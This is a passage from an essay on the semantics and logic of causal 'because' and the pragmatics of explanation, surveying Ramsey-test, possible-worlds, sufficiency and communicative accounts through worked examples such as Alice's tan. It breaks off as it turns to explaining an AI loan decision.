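The rules also don't account for how emphasis affects meaning. Adam is hungry, has an apple and a pear in front of him, and dislikes pears. "Adam *ate* the apple because he was hungry" seems true, but "Adam ate the *apple* because he was hungry" seems false. The calculus treats both as the same sentence.

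Causal explanations may not obey the rules for non-causal "because", which include transitivity. If a hiker ducked because a boulder came loose, and was unhurt because she ducked, transitivity implies that she was unhurt because the boulder came loose. Anyone who finds that conclusion false needs a different logic for causal "because".

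## When is a causal "because" sentence true?

Logicians have studied "if" for much longer than "because", so one way to find a logic for causal "because" is to start from a test for "if". Frank Ramsey described such a test in a footnote. When two people argue about "If q, will p?" and don't know whether q is true, they add q hypothetically to what they know and argue on that basis about p. Robert Stalnaker extended this Ramsey test to people who already have a view about q. They suppose q is true, adjust their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and check whether p is then true.

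Ramsey thought that "because" was merely a variant of "if" for cases in which we know that q is true. As Andreas and Günther explain in *On the Ramsey Test Analysis of ‘Because’* (2018), this makes it far too easy for a because-sentence to pass the Ramsey Test. Suppose you believe that Munich is in Germany and that Lund is in Sweden. Supposing that Munich is in Germany changes none of your beliefs, so you still believe that Lund is in Sweden, and "Lund is in Sweden because Munich is in Germany" passes. So does the reverse. "Because" is factive, so anyone who sincerely asserts a because-sentence already believes both clauses, and every such sentence would pass.

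### Suspending judgement

Andreas and Günther therefore strengthen the test for "p because q", where we already believe both p and q:

1. Suspend judgement about p and about q.
2. Add q to the beliefs that remain.
3. Check whether p now follows.

They represent a person's beliefs as a finite list, and when some beliefs have to be given up, particular facts are given up before general statements. Suppose the list contains "If there is a tower and the sun is shining, there is a shadow", along with the facts that there is a tower, the sun is shining and there is a shadow. If we suspend judgement about the tower and the shadow, we still believe the general statement and that the sun is shining. If we then add that there is a tower, it follows that there is a shadow. If we instead add that there is a shadow, it doesn't follow that there is a tower, because something else might have cast the shadow.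 So there is a shadow because there is a tower, and not the reverse.

This works only if the list is finite. The standard theory of belief change uses sets that contain all their logical consequences. Such a set also contains "If there is a shadow, there is a tower", because that follows from "There is a tower", and the conditional stays in the set when we suspend judgement. The reverse explanation then passes the test too.

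But the direction comes from the general statement on the list. If the list contains one generalisation that lets us infer the length of a flagpole's shadow from its height, and another that lets us infer the height from the shadow, then each fact explains the other under the test. Andreas and Günther accept this result, and say that causal explanations in science seem to need something stricter. The test also inherits Hempel's problem with the hexed salt. "It dissolved because it was hexed" passes for someone who knows that all hexed salt dissolves in water but has never heard that ordinary salt does. This person may be reasonable to accept the sentence, but it is false, so the test is a better guide to when someone should accept a because-sentence than to when it is true.

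Another problem arises when two possible causes of an effect depend on the same condition. Suppose that lightning strikes a forest, someone drops a lit match there, and either would start a fire if oxygen is present. The match and the oxygen together imply the fire, so to suspend judgement about the fire we must give up at least one of them. Since nothing favours one over the other, the theory has us give up both. When we then add the lightning, the fire doesn't follow, because the oxygen is no longer on the list. Andreas and Günther fix this by letting us delete some particular facts before the test. If we first delete the match, the oxygen stays, and "There is a fire because of the lightning" passes.

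### A letter sent by express

Raidl and Rott (2023), in *Towards a logic for ‘because’*, keep the beliefs as they are and ask what happens when we suppose that q is false. Their models contain a set W of possible worlds and a function σ. Given any set of worlds, σ selects the most plausible ones in it, so σ(W) contains the worlds that fit everything we believe. On another reading, σ selects the worlds closest to the actual one, and the theory then gives conditions for truth instead of acceptance. If [q] is the set of worlds in which q is true, "p because q" holds when four conditions are met:

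| In words | Formal clause |
|---|---|
| Supposing q, p is true | σ([q]) ⊆ [p] |
| Supposing not-q, p may be false | σ([not-q]) ⊄ [p] |
| q is true | σ(W) ⊆ [q] |
| p is true | σ(W) ⊆ [p] |

Supposing something we already believe doesn't change our other beliefs, which is why the original Ramsey test was too easy to pass. For the same reason, under their basic assumptions, the condition in the top row follows from those in the bottom two. So the account requires only that p and q are both true and that, if q had been false, p might have been false.

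This means we can't weaken the main clause of a because-sentence, although we can weaken the conclusion of an ordinary "if" sentence. Suppose you pay an extra fee and the post office delivers your letter by express. It is fine to say "Because you paid the fee, your letter was delivered by express." It is odd to say "Because you paid the fee, your letter was delivered", even though a letter delivered by express has been delivered. The ordinary post would have delivered it anyway. In the most plausible worlds without the fee, the letter arrives but not always by express, so the fee only makes a difference to whether it arrives by express. However, if q explains a conjunction, it explains at least one half. In "your letter was delivered and it went by express", the fee explains the second half.

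Raidl and Rott list nine well-known principles for "if" and find that only two also hold for "because". In "p because q", we may replace q with a logically equivalent sentence, and if q explains both p and r, it explains "p and r". One principle that fails is that if q and r each explain p, then "q or r" explains p. Suppose a village has an Irish pub and a Spanish pub, and Pam and Quinn both go to the Irish one and meet. They meet because Pam goes there, since she might otherwise have gone to the Spanish pub and missed him. They also meet because Quinn goes there. But it sounds wrong to say that they meet because Pam or Quinn goes to the Irish pub, since if neither had gone there, both would have been in the Spanish pub and would have met anyway.

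Transitivity fails too, so the logic doesn't force us to say that the hiker was unhurt because the boulder came loose.

Raidl and Rott acknowledge a worse result, which appears in all but their weaker logics. Ann is filling a job, and Bob and Carol are both her protégés. Bob or Carol gets the job because Ann makes the decision, and in fact Carol gets it. In these logics, we can then infer that Carol gets the job because either Ann makes the decision or Bob is appointed, although Bob's appointment would have ruled Carol out.

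### The robot on First Street

McHugh (2023), in *Causation and Modality*, argues that "p because q" can be false even if p might have been false without q. In his example, a robot has to get to Main Street and chooses at random at every fork. If it takes First Street, it must then choose between Road A and Road B, and if it takes Second Street, between Road C and Road D. One day it takes First Street and then Road B. It could not have taken Road B without taking First Street, but it sounds false to say that it took Road B because it took First Street, since it might just as well have taken Road A.

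Now suppose the robot is programmed always to change direction. After turning left into First Street, it has to turn right into Road B, so the sentence is now true. Taking Road B depends on taking First Street in both stories, but only in the second is taking First Street also sufficient for taking Road B. This means roughly that the robot takes Road B in every future that the laws of nature and the circumstances allow. Raidl and Rott's conditions hold in both stories, so they can't explain the difference.

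Sufficiency also explains why a because-clause can be too weak. A bouncer turns 16-year-old Nina away from a bar for over-18s. It is wrong to say that he turned her away because she is under 30, even though he would have let her in if she had been over 30. Being under 30 isn't sufficient for being turned away, since a 25-year-old would have got in.

McHugh accepts that if the robot chooses at random, nothing caused it to take Road B. Kitcher took the same view of an electron that passes through a barrier by chance. This view is harder to accept for paresis, which most patients with untreated syphilis never develop. If chance alone determines which of them do, it is never true that a patient developed paresis because the syphilis went untreated. If some unknown feature of the patient determines it, we can treat that feature as part of the circumstances, much as we assume the power is on when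 we say a light came on because Alice flicked the switch. So whether an ordinary medical explanation is true may depend on facts no doctor knows.

The verb "cause" differs from "because" in that its subject can refer to a particular event. Suppose Gonzalo bets on green at roulette, with a 1 in 37 chance of winning, and wins. McHugh finds "The fact that the ball rolled on the wheel caused Gonzalo to win" unacceptable, but "The ball's roll on the wheel caused Gonzalo to win" fine. "The ball's roll" can refer to the particular roll that took place, including where the ball ended up. The clause "because the ball rolled on the wheel" states only that the ball rolled, which was not sufficient for it to land on green.

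Other causal verbs may have requirements of their own. McHugh reports that Nadathur and Lauer hold that "make", as in "Gurung made the children dance", requires more than counterfactual dependence, whereas "cause" does not. The robot example is evidence against their claim about "cause", since "Taking First Street caused it to take Road B" is as bad as the because-sentence when the robot chooses at random. Verbs that name the result, such as "open", are more restrictive. If Ann persuades Ben to open a window, she causes it to open, but she doesn't open it.

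### Producing an effect

A cause must also produce its effect. McHugh says that q produces p when a chain leads from q to p in which each stage depends on earlier ones. He uses this to distinguish Suzy's throw, which broke the bottle, from Billy's, which came too late.

A causal "because" sentence is true only if the cause was sufficient *to produce* the effect. It isn't enough that the cause produced the effect and was also sufficient for it. In one example, Alice's parents have decided to buy a teddy for any of their children who doesn't win one at the funfair. Alice enters a game, presses a button at a lucky moment and wins a teddy. Entering the game produced the teddy she got, and it was sufficient for getting one, because she was certain to get one somehow. Yet it sounds false that she got a teddy because she entered the game, and true that she got one because she won. Entering wasn't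 sufficient to produce the effect, because it didn't guarantee that the teddy would come from the game.

That still isn't enough. In an example of Ned Hall's, an engineer flips a railway switch, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train reaches the station. Flipping the switch was sufficient to produce the arrival, by way of the right-hand track, but it is false that the train arrived because she flipped the switch. McHugh follows Carolina Sartorio in explaining this by a symmetry. If the engineer had left the switch alone, her doing so would have produced the arrival in the same way, by the left-hand track. Suzy's case lacks this symmetry. If she had not thrown, the bottle would have broken because of Billy's throw, not because of her failure to throw.

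On McHugh's full account, "p because q" is true if and only if

- q is true,
- q is sufficient for q to produce p, and
- not-q is not sufficient for not-q to produce p.

### A silent "only"

The last of these conditions is deliberately weak. Reyna was born in Bolton, in England, but received a Danish passport because her mother was born in Copenhagen. If her mother had not been born in Copenhagen, Reyna might still have received the passport, since her mother might have been born in Aarhus, which is also in Denmark. But her mother might instead have been born outside Denmark, and then Reyna would not have received it. McHugh requires only that some such possibility exists. A because-clause can therefore be more specific than necessary, as "Copenhagen" is, but it can't be too general, as "under 30" is.

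Raidl and Rott's condition also concerns what might have happened, but only in the most plausible or closest worlds where the mother was born elsewhere. If she was born in Denmark in all of those worlds, the sentence about Reyna is false.

Why should "because" combine a strong demand about q with a weak one about not-q? *Exhaustification in the semantics of cause and because* (2023) proposes that the meaning of both words contains a silent "only". McHugh (2021) sets out the derivation in a handout with the same title. In a simple version that ignores production, we start from a single claim:

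Given the circumstances, q guarantees p.

The silent "only" keeps this claim and denies its alternatives. The sole alternative replaces q with not-q, so the result is

q guarantees p, and it is not the case that not-q guarantees p.

Denying that not-q guarantees p means that p might have been false without q, not that it would have been. The audible "only" works the same way. "The effect is guaranteed only if the cause occurs" implies that there is no guarantee without the cause, but leaves open that the effect might happen anyway. To get the full account, we replace "p" in the original claim with "q produces p", then swap q for not-q throughout.

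The derivation explains why the two demands differ in strength, but McHugh stipulates that not-q supplies the only alternative. The silent "only" also behaves unusually under negation. "Fionn passed syntax or semantics" normally suggests that he didn't pass both, which many linguists attribute to a similar silent element. That element disappears in "Fionn didn't pass syntax or semantics", which means that he passed neither. The silent "only" in "because" seems to stay. We can truly deny that the train arrived because the engineer flipped the switch, even when the only thing wrong with that claim is that the train would have arrived anyway. The 2023 article concludes that the silent "only" is part of the meaning of "because".

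Since one claim yields both demands, they must also be judged in the same circumstances. Suppose that First Street leads only to Road B, that the robot turned into it by chance on Tuesday, and that the robot prefers roads with trees. It sounds false to say that the robot took Road B because of this preference. In Monday's circumstances, the preference didn't guarantee Road B, because the robot might have turned the other way. In Wednesday's circumstances, the robot would have taken Road B whatever it preferred. The sentence would be true if we could use Wednesday's circumstances to judge whether the preference guaranteed Road B and Monday's to judge whether it could have made a difference. Since the sentence sounds false, McHugh concludes that we can't mix the two.

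McHugh uses a legal example to argue for the weak demand. In 2013 Gerald Bostock joined a gay softball league, and his employer, a county in Georgia, fired him. American law forbids firing anyone because of their sex, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled for Bostock, six to three. The dissenting judges objected that if Bostock had been a woman, he might have been attracted to women, and the county would still have fired him. McHugh replies that "because" requires only that a woman in his place might have kept the job, as a woman attracted to men would have.

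The reply covers only half of McHugh's own account, which also requires that being a man was sufficient for the firing. The county did not fire men in general, so being a man was sufficient only if we count Bostock's attraction to men among the circumstances. If both demands must use the same circumstances, the woman we imagine in his place is also attracted to men, and she would certainly have kept the job. Bostock's case then meets the strong demand as well. The judges disagreed about which facts to hold fixed, and the silent "only" doesn't determine that.

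### Three verdicts on one tan

Alice went to sunny Rome and to a tanning salon, and either alone would have tanned her. Did she tan because she was in Rome?

On Andreas and Günther's account, we list two general statements, "Anyone who is in Rome when it is sunny gets tanned" and "Anyone who goes to the salon gets tanned", together with the facts. If we suspend judgement about Rome and the tan, we must also suspend judgement about the salon, since the tan would follow from it. We keep the sunshine, so when we add Rome back, the tan follows. The sun and the salon pass the test in the same way. Unlike the lightning and the match, the two routes to a tan share no condition, so even the unrepaired test gives this result.

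On Raidl and Rott's account, "Alice is tanned because she was in Rome" fails. If we suppose that she was not in Rome, she still goes to the salon in the most plausible worlds, so she is tanned in all of them. Sentences that cite the sun or the salon fail too. "She is tanned because she was in Rome and went to the salon" also fails, since if one of these were false, the other would probably still be true. "She is tanned because she was in Rome *or* went to the salon" passes, because here we suppose that she did neither. Raidl and Rott get the same pattern for two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same time, and find it satisfying, though they admit that many lawyers and philosophers count each shot as a cause. Halpern's 2015 definition also removes both visits, but calls the cause "Rome and the salon", where Raidl and Rott use "or".

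McHugh's account requires more information than the equation E = (A and B) or C contains, because production takes time. Suppose Alice came home from Rome already tanned and went to the salon the next day. A chain of dependence leads from the trip to her tan on the day she returned, but none leads from the salon, since she would have been just as tanned without it.

| Alice is tanned because… | Andreas and Günther | Raidl and Rott | McHugh, if Rome came first |
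|---|---|---|---|
| she was in Rome | Yes | No | Yes |
| it was sunny there | Yes | No | Yes |
| she went to the salon | Yes | No | No |

McHugh's verdicts seem the most natural for this story, but they depend on the order of events. If the sun and the lamps had acted at the same moment, neither route alone would seem to have a chain of dependence leading all the way to the tan, and his account would do no better than Raidl and Rott's. The verdict on Rome also depends on treating the sunny weather as given. When Alice boarded the plane, it might still have rained all week, and relative to that moment the trip was no more sufficient for a tan than First Street was for Road B. Her answer to Bob is true only if we count the sunshine among the circumstances.

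### Is snow white because snow is white?

Any true sentence that could have been false explains itself on Raidl and Rott's account. Snow is white, and if we suppose that it isn't, then it isn't, so all four conditions hold for "Snow is white because snow is white". Schnieder's logic of non-causal "because" forbids this. Their other disagreements are just as sharp. In the table, p and q are both true and each could have been false:

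| Sentence | Schnieder | Raidl and Rott |
|---|---|---|
| p because p | Never | Always |
| not-not-p because p | Always | Always |
| p because not-not-p | Never | Always |
| (p and q) because p | Always | Always |
| (p or q) because p | Always | Only if q might have been false without p |
| (p or not-p) because p | Always | Never |

Raidl and Rott suggest treating "p because p" as a limiting case, to be settled by whichever theory is best overall. In their models, the meaning of a sentence is just the set of worlds in which it is true. Since p and not-not-p are true in the same worlds, banning "p because p" would also ban "not-not-p because p", which Schnieder wants to keep. For the same reason, if they say that the set {Socrates} exists because Socrates exists, they must also say that Socrates exists because {Socrates} exists. They describe their assumption that logically equivalent sentences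 are interchangeable as a simplification.

They also allow two different facts to explain each other, and defend this with the example "Carol is at home, because her apartment is lit." This is the evidential use of "because", which gives a reason for believing the main clause. A logic meant to cover evidence as well as explanation can't require asymmetry, because the apartment being lit is evidence that Carol is at home, and her being at home is evidence that it is lit.

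The two logics have a little in common. Both make "because" factive, and in both, if r explains p and r explains q, then r explains "p and q". Schnieder can derive this second rule, since "p and q" is true because p, and p is true because r. If "because" has a single general meaning, its logic may contain little more than these shared rules, and the remaining rules would belong to grounding, causation or evidence. If the word is ambiguous, each sense can have its own full logic. But ambiguity wouldn't justify "p because p". "The light is on because the light is on" is no better as a causal explanation than as a non-causal one, so Raidl and Rott's logic needs revising even for the causal sense.

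### Rules that already explain

The computer scientist Alexander Bochman's calculus takes explanatory rules as basic, rather than defining explanation in terms of "if" or possible worlds. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) connects this calculus with Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why. We can deduce that planets are near from the fact that they don't twinkle. But their nearness is the reason they don't twinkle, so only the deduction from nearness to not twinkling shows why its conclusion is true.

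Bochman writes "q ⇒ p" for a rule by which knowing why q is true leads to knowing why p is true. In an example that Eelink and colleagues use, a road runs through a field with a sprinkler, and a sensor turns the sprinkler on in sunny weather:

- cloudy ⇒ rain
- not cloudy ⇒ sprinkler on
- rain ⇒ wet road
- sprinkler on ⇒ wet road
- wet road ⇒ slippery road

If the road is slippery, we can deduce that it is wet, but no rule leads from "slippery" to "wet", so its being slippery doesn't explain why it is wet.

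Explanations have to start somewhere, so the calculus needs a list of external premises, facts that require no explanation within the subject at hand. Here they include the state of the sky, which we can leave meteorologists to explain. Everything else needs an explanation that starts from these premises. If we see rain, we can conclude that it is cloudy, since no other rule would explain the rain. But the clouds explain the rain, not the reverse, even though we learned about the rain first.

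The calculus also contains a harmless version of "p because p". We may write "sprinkler off ⇒ sprinkler off" because the sprinkler's being off is an external premise. The formula means only that this fact needs no explanation within the subject being studied, not that it caused itself.

Bochman's "⇒" doesn't quite mean "because", however. As Eelink and colleagues present it, explanation is compatible with ordinary deduction on both sides. So if paying the fee explains why your letter was delivered by express, it also explains why your letter was delivered, an inference that Raidl and Rott reject. The calculus determines what we can explain from given premises. To get the truth conditions of "because", we would have to add a requirement that the premises make a difference. Whoever writes the rules also chooses the direction of explanation. If we write "pole ⇒ shadow" and leave out "shadow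 ⇒ pole", the shadow doesn't explain the flagpole, but only an experiment or background knowledge can justify that choice.

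## Does a good explanation depend on who is asking?

"Adam ate the apple because he was hungry" seems true with the stress on "ate" but false with the stress on "apple". In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) traces such differences to the questions people have in mind. Adam's hunger is a good answer if we want to know why he ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve, but a bad one if we want to know why he ate the apple instead of some other fruit, since a hungry man could have eaten either.

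For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

- The topic is the fact that the question asks about.
- The contrast class contains the topic and the alternatives to it.
- The relevance relation determines what kind of reason would count as an answer.

Suppose a father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is cheeky if the father wants to know whether they are expecting visitors. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it is what he needs to know. The topic and the alternative (the light being off) are the same in both cases, but the father wants a different kind of reason.

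Contrast also matters in explaining paresis, which most people with untreated syphilis never develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it when his brothers don't, "He had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. If everyone at his country club had untreated syphilis and someone asks why he is the one with paresis, that answer doesn't explain the difference between him and the other members.

On van Fraassen's theory, the answer "because A" is true if the topic and A are true, the alternatives are false, and A is the relevant kind of reason. How good the answer is depends on how probable A is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men, only because women tended to apply to departments with low admission rates. If Janet was rejected,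 the answer "She applied to the history department" makes the answer "She is a woman" irrelevant.

An answer can favour the topic over its alternatives while making it less probable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, and ten of them, including the actual one, start with a probability of 0.099 each. If the answer lowers the actual outcome's probability to 0.090 and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999, each of those has a probability of about 0.001. The actual outcome is then about 100 times as probable as any other, although it is slightly less probable than before.

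*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects the view that an explanation's truth depends on a contrast or relevance relation supplied by the context. If the paper is right, both sentences about Adam may be true, and the second may sound false only because it answers the wrong question.

### The tower and the stars

Van Fraassen also tries to show that context can reverse the direction of explanation. In his story, a guest asks why a tower's shadow reaches the terrace. His host says that the tower is 175 feet high, one foot for each year since the birth of Marie Antoinette. A housemaid says instead that the host built the tower on the spot where he killed a woman he loved, and made it tall enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. Van Fraassen thinks that in the maid's story the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

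But even in her story, the host's desire for a long shadow explains the tower's height, and he had that desire before anyone built the tower. Van Fraassen himself says the relevant factor here is a person's desires. The story therefore doesn't show that a shadow can explain a tower's height.

Kitcher and Salmon made a more general objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). Van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limits on the relevance relation, so for any two truths we can choose a relation that connects only those two. In a context with that relation, the first is the only explanation of the second. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and counts only the influence of the stars as relevant. A true description of the sky that day then seems to qualify as an answer.

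Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen does limit relevance, though not in the formal definition. He says that only scientifically relevant factors can be relevant to an explanation, and that context then determines which of them are. Since astral influence is not part of accepted science, we should reject the question about Kennedy instead of answering it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstood the role of context.

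The reply deals with astrology, but only by taking the relevant factors from science. It doesn't explain what makes a factor scientifically relevant, which is what Hempel, Salmon and Woodward were trying to do. Lloyd and Anderson also accept that people with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question. It may be reasonable for these people to look for an answer in the stars, but it doesn't follow that the stars had anything to do with Kennedy's death.

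### Smith, Jones and the missing cause

Probability isn't enough to make an answer favour one alternative over another, as the example of vitamin C and colds showed. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton starts from causes instead. He says that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative.

If Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had syphilis. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year and not last year. It can't explain why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not, but India's failure to store enough food may.

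David Lewis had proposed a similar rule, that we should cite a cause of the actual event that would not have caused the alternative. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would satisfy Lewis's rule even if Oxford had invited him too, but it would then no longer explain his choice. On Lipton's rule, the invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him.

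Lipton compares his rule to a controlled experiment, in which we look for a difference between a case where the effect occurs and a similar case where it doesn't. He thinks we often want to know how Smith's own history would have differed if Smith had stayed healthy. Since we can't observe that, we use Jones, who did stay healthy, as a stand-in.

The rule is incomplete, as Lipton admits. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, so we need to know why only Oxford's failure to invite him matters. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is only one thermometer, and no second case in which the temperature didn't rise. There may also be several differences between the two cases, and some may work against others.

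### What the listener already knows

Peter Gärdenfors, who devised the original version of the story about Alice's tan, thought that we ask for explanations of facts that surprise us. On his account, we explain a fact to someone by giving them information that would have made the fact less surprising if they had known it beforehand.

Suppose that before seeing Alice, Bob thought there was a 20 percent chance that she had been in Rome, a 50 percent chance that it had been sunny there and a 20 percent chance that she had been to a tanning salon, all independent of one another. He would have put the chance that she was tanned at 28 percent. If he had known that she had been in Rome, he would have put it at 60 percent, so the trip makes her tan less surprising.

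But Harding and colleagues point out that even learning that a man takes birth control pills could make his failure to become pregnant less surprising to someone with the right background beliefs. Gärdenfors later tried to include causation by asking whether the explanans raises the probability of the explanandum once we stop assuming that the explanans is true.

Halpern and Pearl kept his idea that explanations are relative to what a person knows, but replaced surprise with their definition of actual cause. Something explains a fact to a listener, on their basic definition, if it meets four conditions:

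1. The listener knows that the fact is true.
2. In every situation the listener considers possible, if the explanans is true, it is a cause of the fact.
3. No smaller part of the explanans meets the second condition.
4. The listener doesn't already know that the explanans is true.

For example, someone might ask why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If they know that asbestos causes cancer, they need to hear that he worked with it for years. If they know about his job instead, they need to hear how asbestos fibres are connected with cancer. A more general version of the definition allows an explanation to include such causal information.

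Harding and colleagues object to every condition except the first. Under the second condition, Alice's answer "I was in Rome" doesn't explain her tan to Bob, since for all he knows it rained in Rome and she went to a salon. Only "I was in Rome and it was sunny" would explain it. Halpern and Pearl call the shorter answer a partial explanation. Harding and colleagues argue that the definition requires Bob to be sure of the causal story before he hears the explanation, when the point of the explanation is to tell him that story.

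The third condition can exclude the best answer. If Bob's roommates Charlie and Dana both drank his milk, and either alone would have emptied the carton, naming one of them is enough to satisfy the definition. But Bob wants to know whom to confront, so he needs both names.

Suppose Bob knows that a house had a thatched roof and that it burned down after a drought, but doesn't know which of these things causes fires. If he asks why the house burned down, "Because it had a thatched roof" is a good answer even though he already knows about the roof, since he learns that the roof mattered.

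### Bob hears Alice's answer

Harding and colleagues drop these three conditions. For them, "because" is true whenever the explanans is an actual cause, and everything else that makes an explanation good should follow from how people communicate. They begin with a literal listener, who believes what he hears and rules out every possibility in which it would be false. With the probabilities above, Bob's beliefs about the tan change like this (rounded to the nearest percent):

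| In Rome | Sunny there | Salon | When Bob sees the tan | After "because I was in Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 29% | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7% | 20% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 7% | 0% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29% | 0% |
| No | No | Yes | 29% | 0% |

Alice didn't mention the weather, but Bob can now be certain it was sunny, because otherwise the trip would not have caused her tan. If she had told him that she had been in Rome, but not as an explanation of her tan, he could not have ruled out the third row.

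A pragmatic speaker comes next. She predicts how a literal listener will react to each answer and chooses the one that is most useful for his decision, minus the effort of saying and understanding it. Finally, a pragmatic listener infers why the speaker chose those words. Suppose Alice would mention either Rome or the salon, and would choose at random if both were causes. When Bob hears "Rome", the chance that she didn't go to a salon rises from 80 to 89 percent, because if she had gone to one, she might have mentioned that instead.

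An explanation is good, on this account, to the extent that it leads the pragmatic listener to better decisions than he would have made without it. The speaker often doesn't know which decisions he faces, so Harding and colleagues propose a "manipulation game" as a substitute. The listener chooses one variable to control. We then go through all the ways things might have been, weighted by their probability, and he scores whenever a change to his variable would change the outcome. For the tan, the scores are:

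- Rome: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, since the trip matters only if it is sunny there and she avoids the salon.
- Sun: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, since the sun matters only if she is in Rome and avoids the salon.
- Salon: 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90, since the salon matters unless she is in sunny Rome.

Bob should therefore choose the salon. But he could have worked this out before Alice answered, because he already knew the equation and the probabilities, and the scores don't depend on what she actually did. Her answer doesn't help him in this game, though it could help with another decision, such as whether to ask her for the salon's address. Listeners gain in this game by learning how an outcome depends on other things, so it suits those who don't yet know that.

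### Which cause to mention

Harding and colleagues apply the game to the house fire, where Bob knows about the roof and the drought but not how the fire depended on them. Suppose that one house in ten has a thatched roof and that there is a drought four years in ten. If Alice mentions the roof, Bob will choose to control the roof, and if she mentions the drought, he will choose the drought. His score then depends on how such fires start:

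| A fire needs | Score for the roof | Score for the drought | Alice should mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 0.1 | The roof |
| Either one | 0.6 | 0.9 | The drought |

When a fire needs both a drought and a thatched roof, it is better to mention the rarer factor, because the other is more often in place already. When either is enough, it is better to mention the more common one. Harding and colleagues cite several experiments in which people chose causes this way. If Alice mentions the rare thatched roof, Bob, as a pragmatic listener, can infer that the fire probably needed the drought too.

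The account also explains why a cause should be described at the right level of detail. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. Alice's explanation, "because it is scarlet", is true, but Bob would infer that the pigeon ignores other shades of red, since otherwise she would have said "red". If he wants to buy more targets, he will buy only scarlet ones, even though any shade of red would work.

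Alice keeps her explanations simple because longer answers take more effort. Naming both milk thieves is more useful than naming one, but if the longer answer takes enough extra effort, she will name only one. If Bob is only deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof, mentioning the drought as well takes effort and doesn't help him. An answer can also help even if it cites a cause Bob already knew about. Suppose he was late to meet Charlie, knows that this annoyed him, and wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. If Alice says only "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday didn't matter.

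Van Fraassen quotes an example in which a physician attributes a death on the road to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner. He says the answers can't simply be combined, because the planner imagines different shrubs and the same brakes, while the carriage-builder imagines the reverse. But all four answers can be true. Harding and colleagues reply that each person describes a different part of one causal model and chooses the part that matters to the audience. For example, a physician who also witnessed the crash should not talk about haemorrhages when she has to testify about the driver.

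The audience therefore decides which of these answers is useful, but not whether the brakes were defective or whether the defect contributed to the death. The audience also helps determine the question, and a different question can have a different true answer. Once the question and the meaning of "because" are fixed, a listener's wishes and beliefs can't make something a cause if it contributed nothing. Harding and colleagues' measure of goodness can't replace the requirement that a cause actually contributed, because it counts only what the listener gains, so a false explanation would score well if it happened to lead Bob to the best decision.

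### What people find convincing

Experiments on explanation measure what people prefer, which may differ from what is true. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave 18 philosophy students a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one and has none left. The students rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and −1.2 for the same statement about the assistant.

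The two people did the same thing, so the difference seems to come from the rule that the professor broke. Rarity can't easily explain it, because in the story professors often take pens too. To account for this result, the manipulation game would have to give extra weight to situations in which people follow the rules, not just to common ones.

In 2007, Tania Lombrozo studied people's preference for simple explanations, using imaginary diseases among aliens. An alien has two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease, and they needed disproportionately strong evidence before they would favour the pair. This preference can lead to mistakes. Suppose the single disease affects one alien in 1,000 and each of the others independently affects one in 20. One alien in 400 then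 has both of the others, so the pair is two and a half times as likely.

The effort of speaking can explain why people give short explanations, but not why they think short explanations are more likely to be true. People also don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes. Harding and colleagues cite studies in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned more causal mechanisms.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In studies published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants, 16 graduate students in the first study, then wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. In later studies, people were less overconfident about the plots of films and about facts such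 as the capitals of countries, so it is apparently easier to notice that you don't know a fact than that you can't explain something.

An irrelevant detail can make a bad explanation more satisfying. In experiments published in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave 81 adults with no training in neuroscience descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. Some explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the reasoning. On a scale from −3 to 3, bad explanations received an average rating of about −0.7 without the mention of the brain and about 0.2 with it. Students taking a neuroscience course made a similar mistake, but experts in neuroscience did not.

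## What must be shown to explain one output of an AI model?

The formula for Alice's tan can also serve as a bank's rule for loans. Let A be 1 if an applicant has a high income, B be 1 if she has no debt, C be 1 if she has a guarantor, and E be 1 if the AI model approves her loan. As before,

E = (A and B) or C.

Suppose Priya meets all three conditions and the AI model approves her loan. Someone who asks why may want to know why the model gave this output, why things in the world are as they are, or whether the bank was justified in lending.

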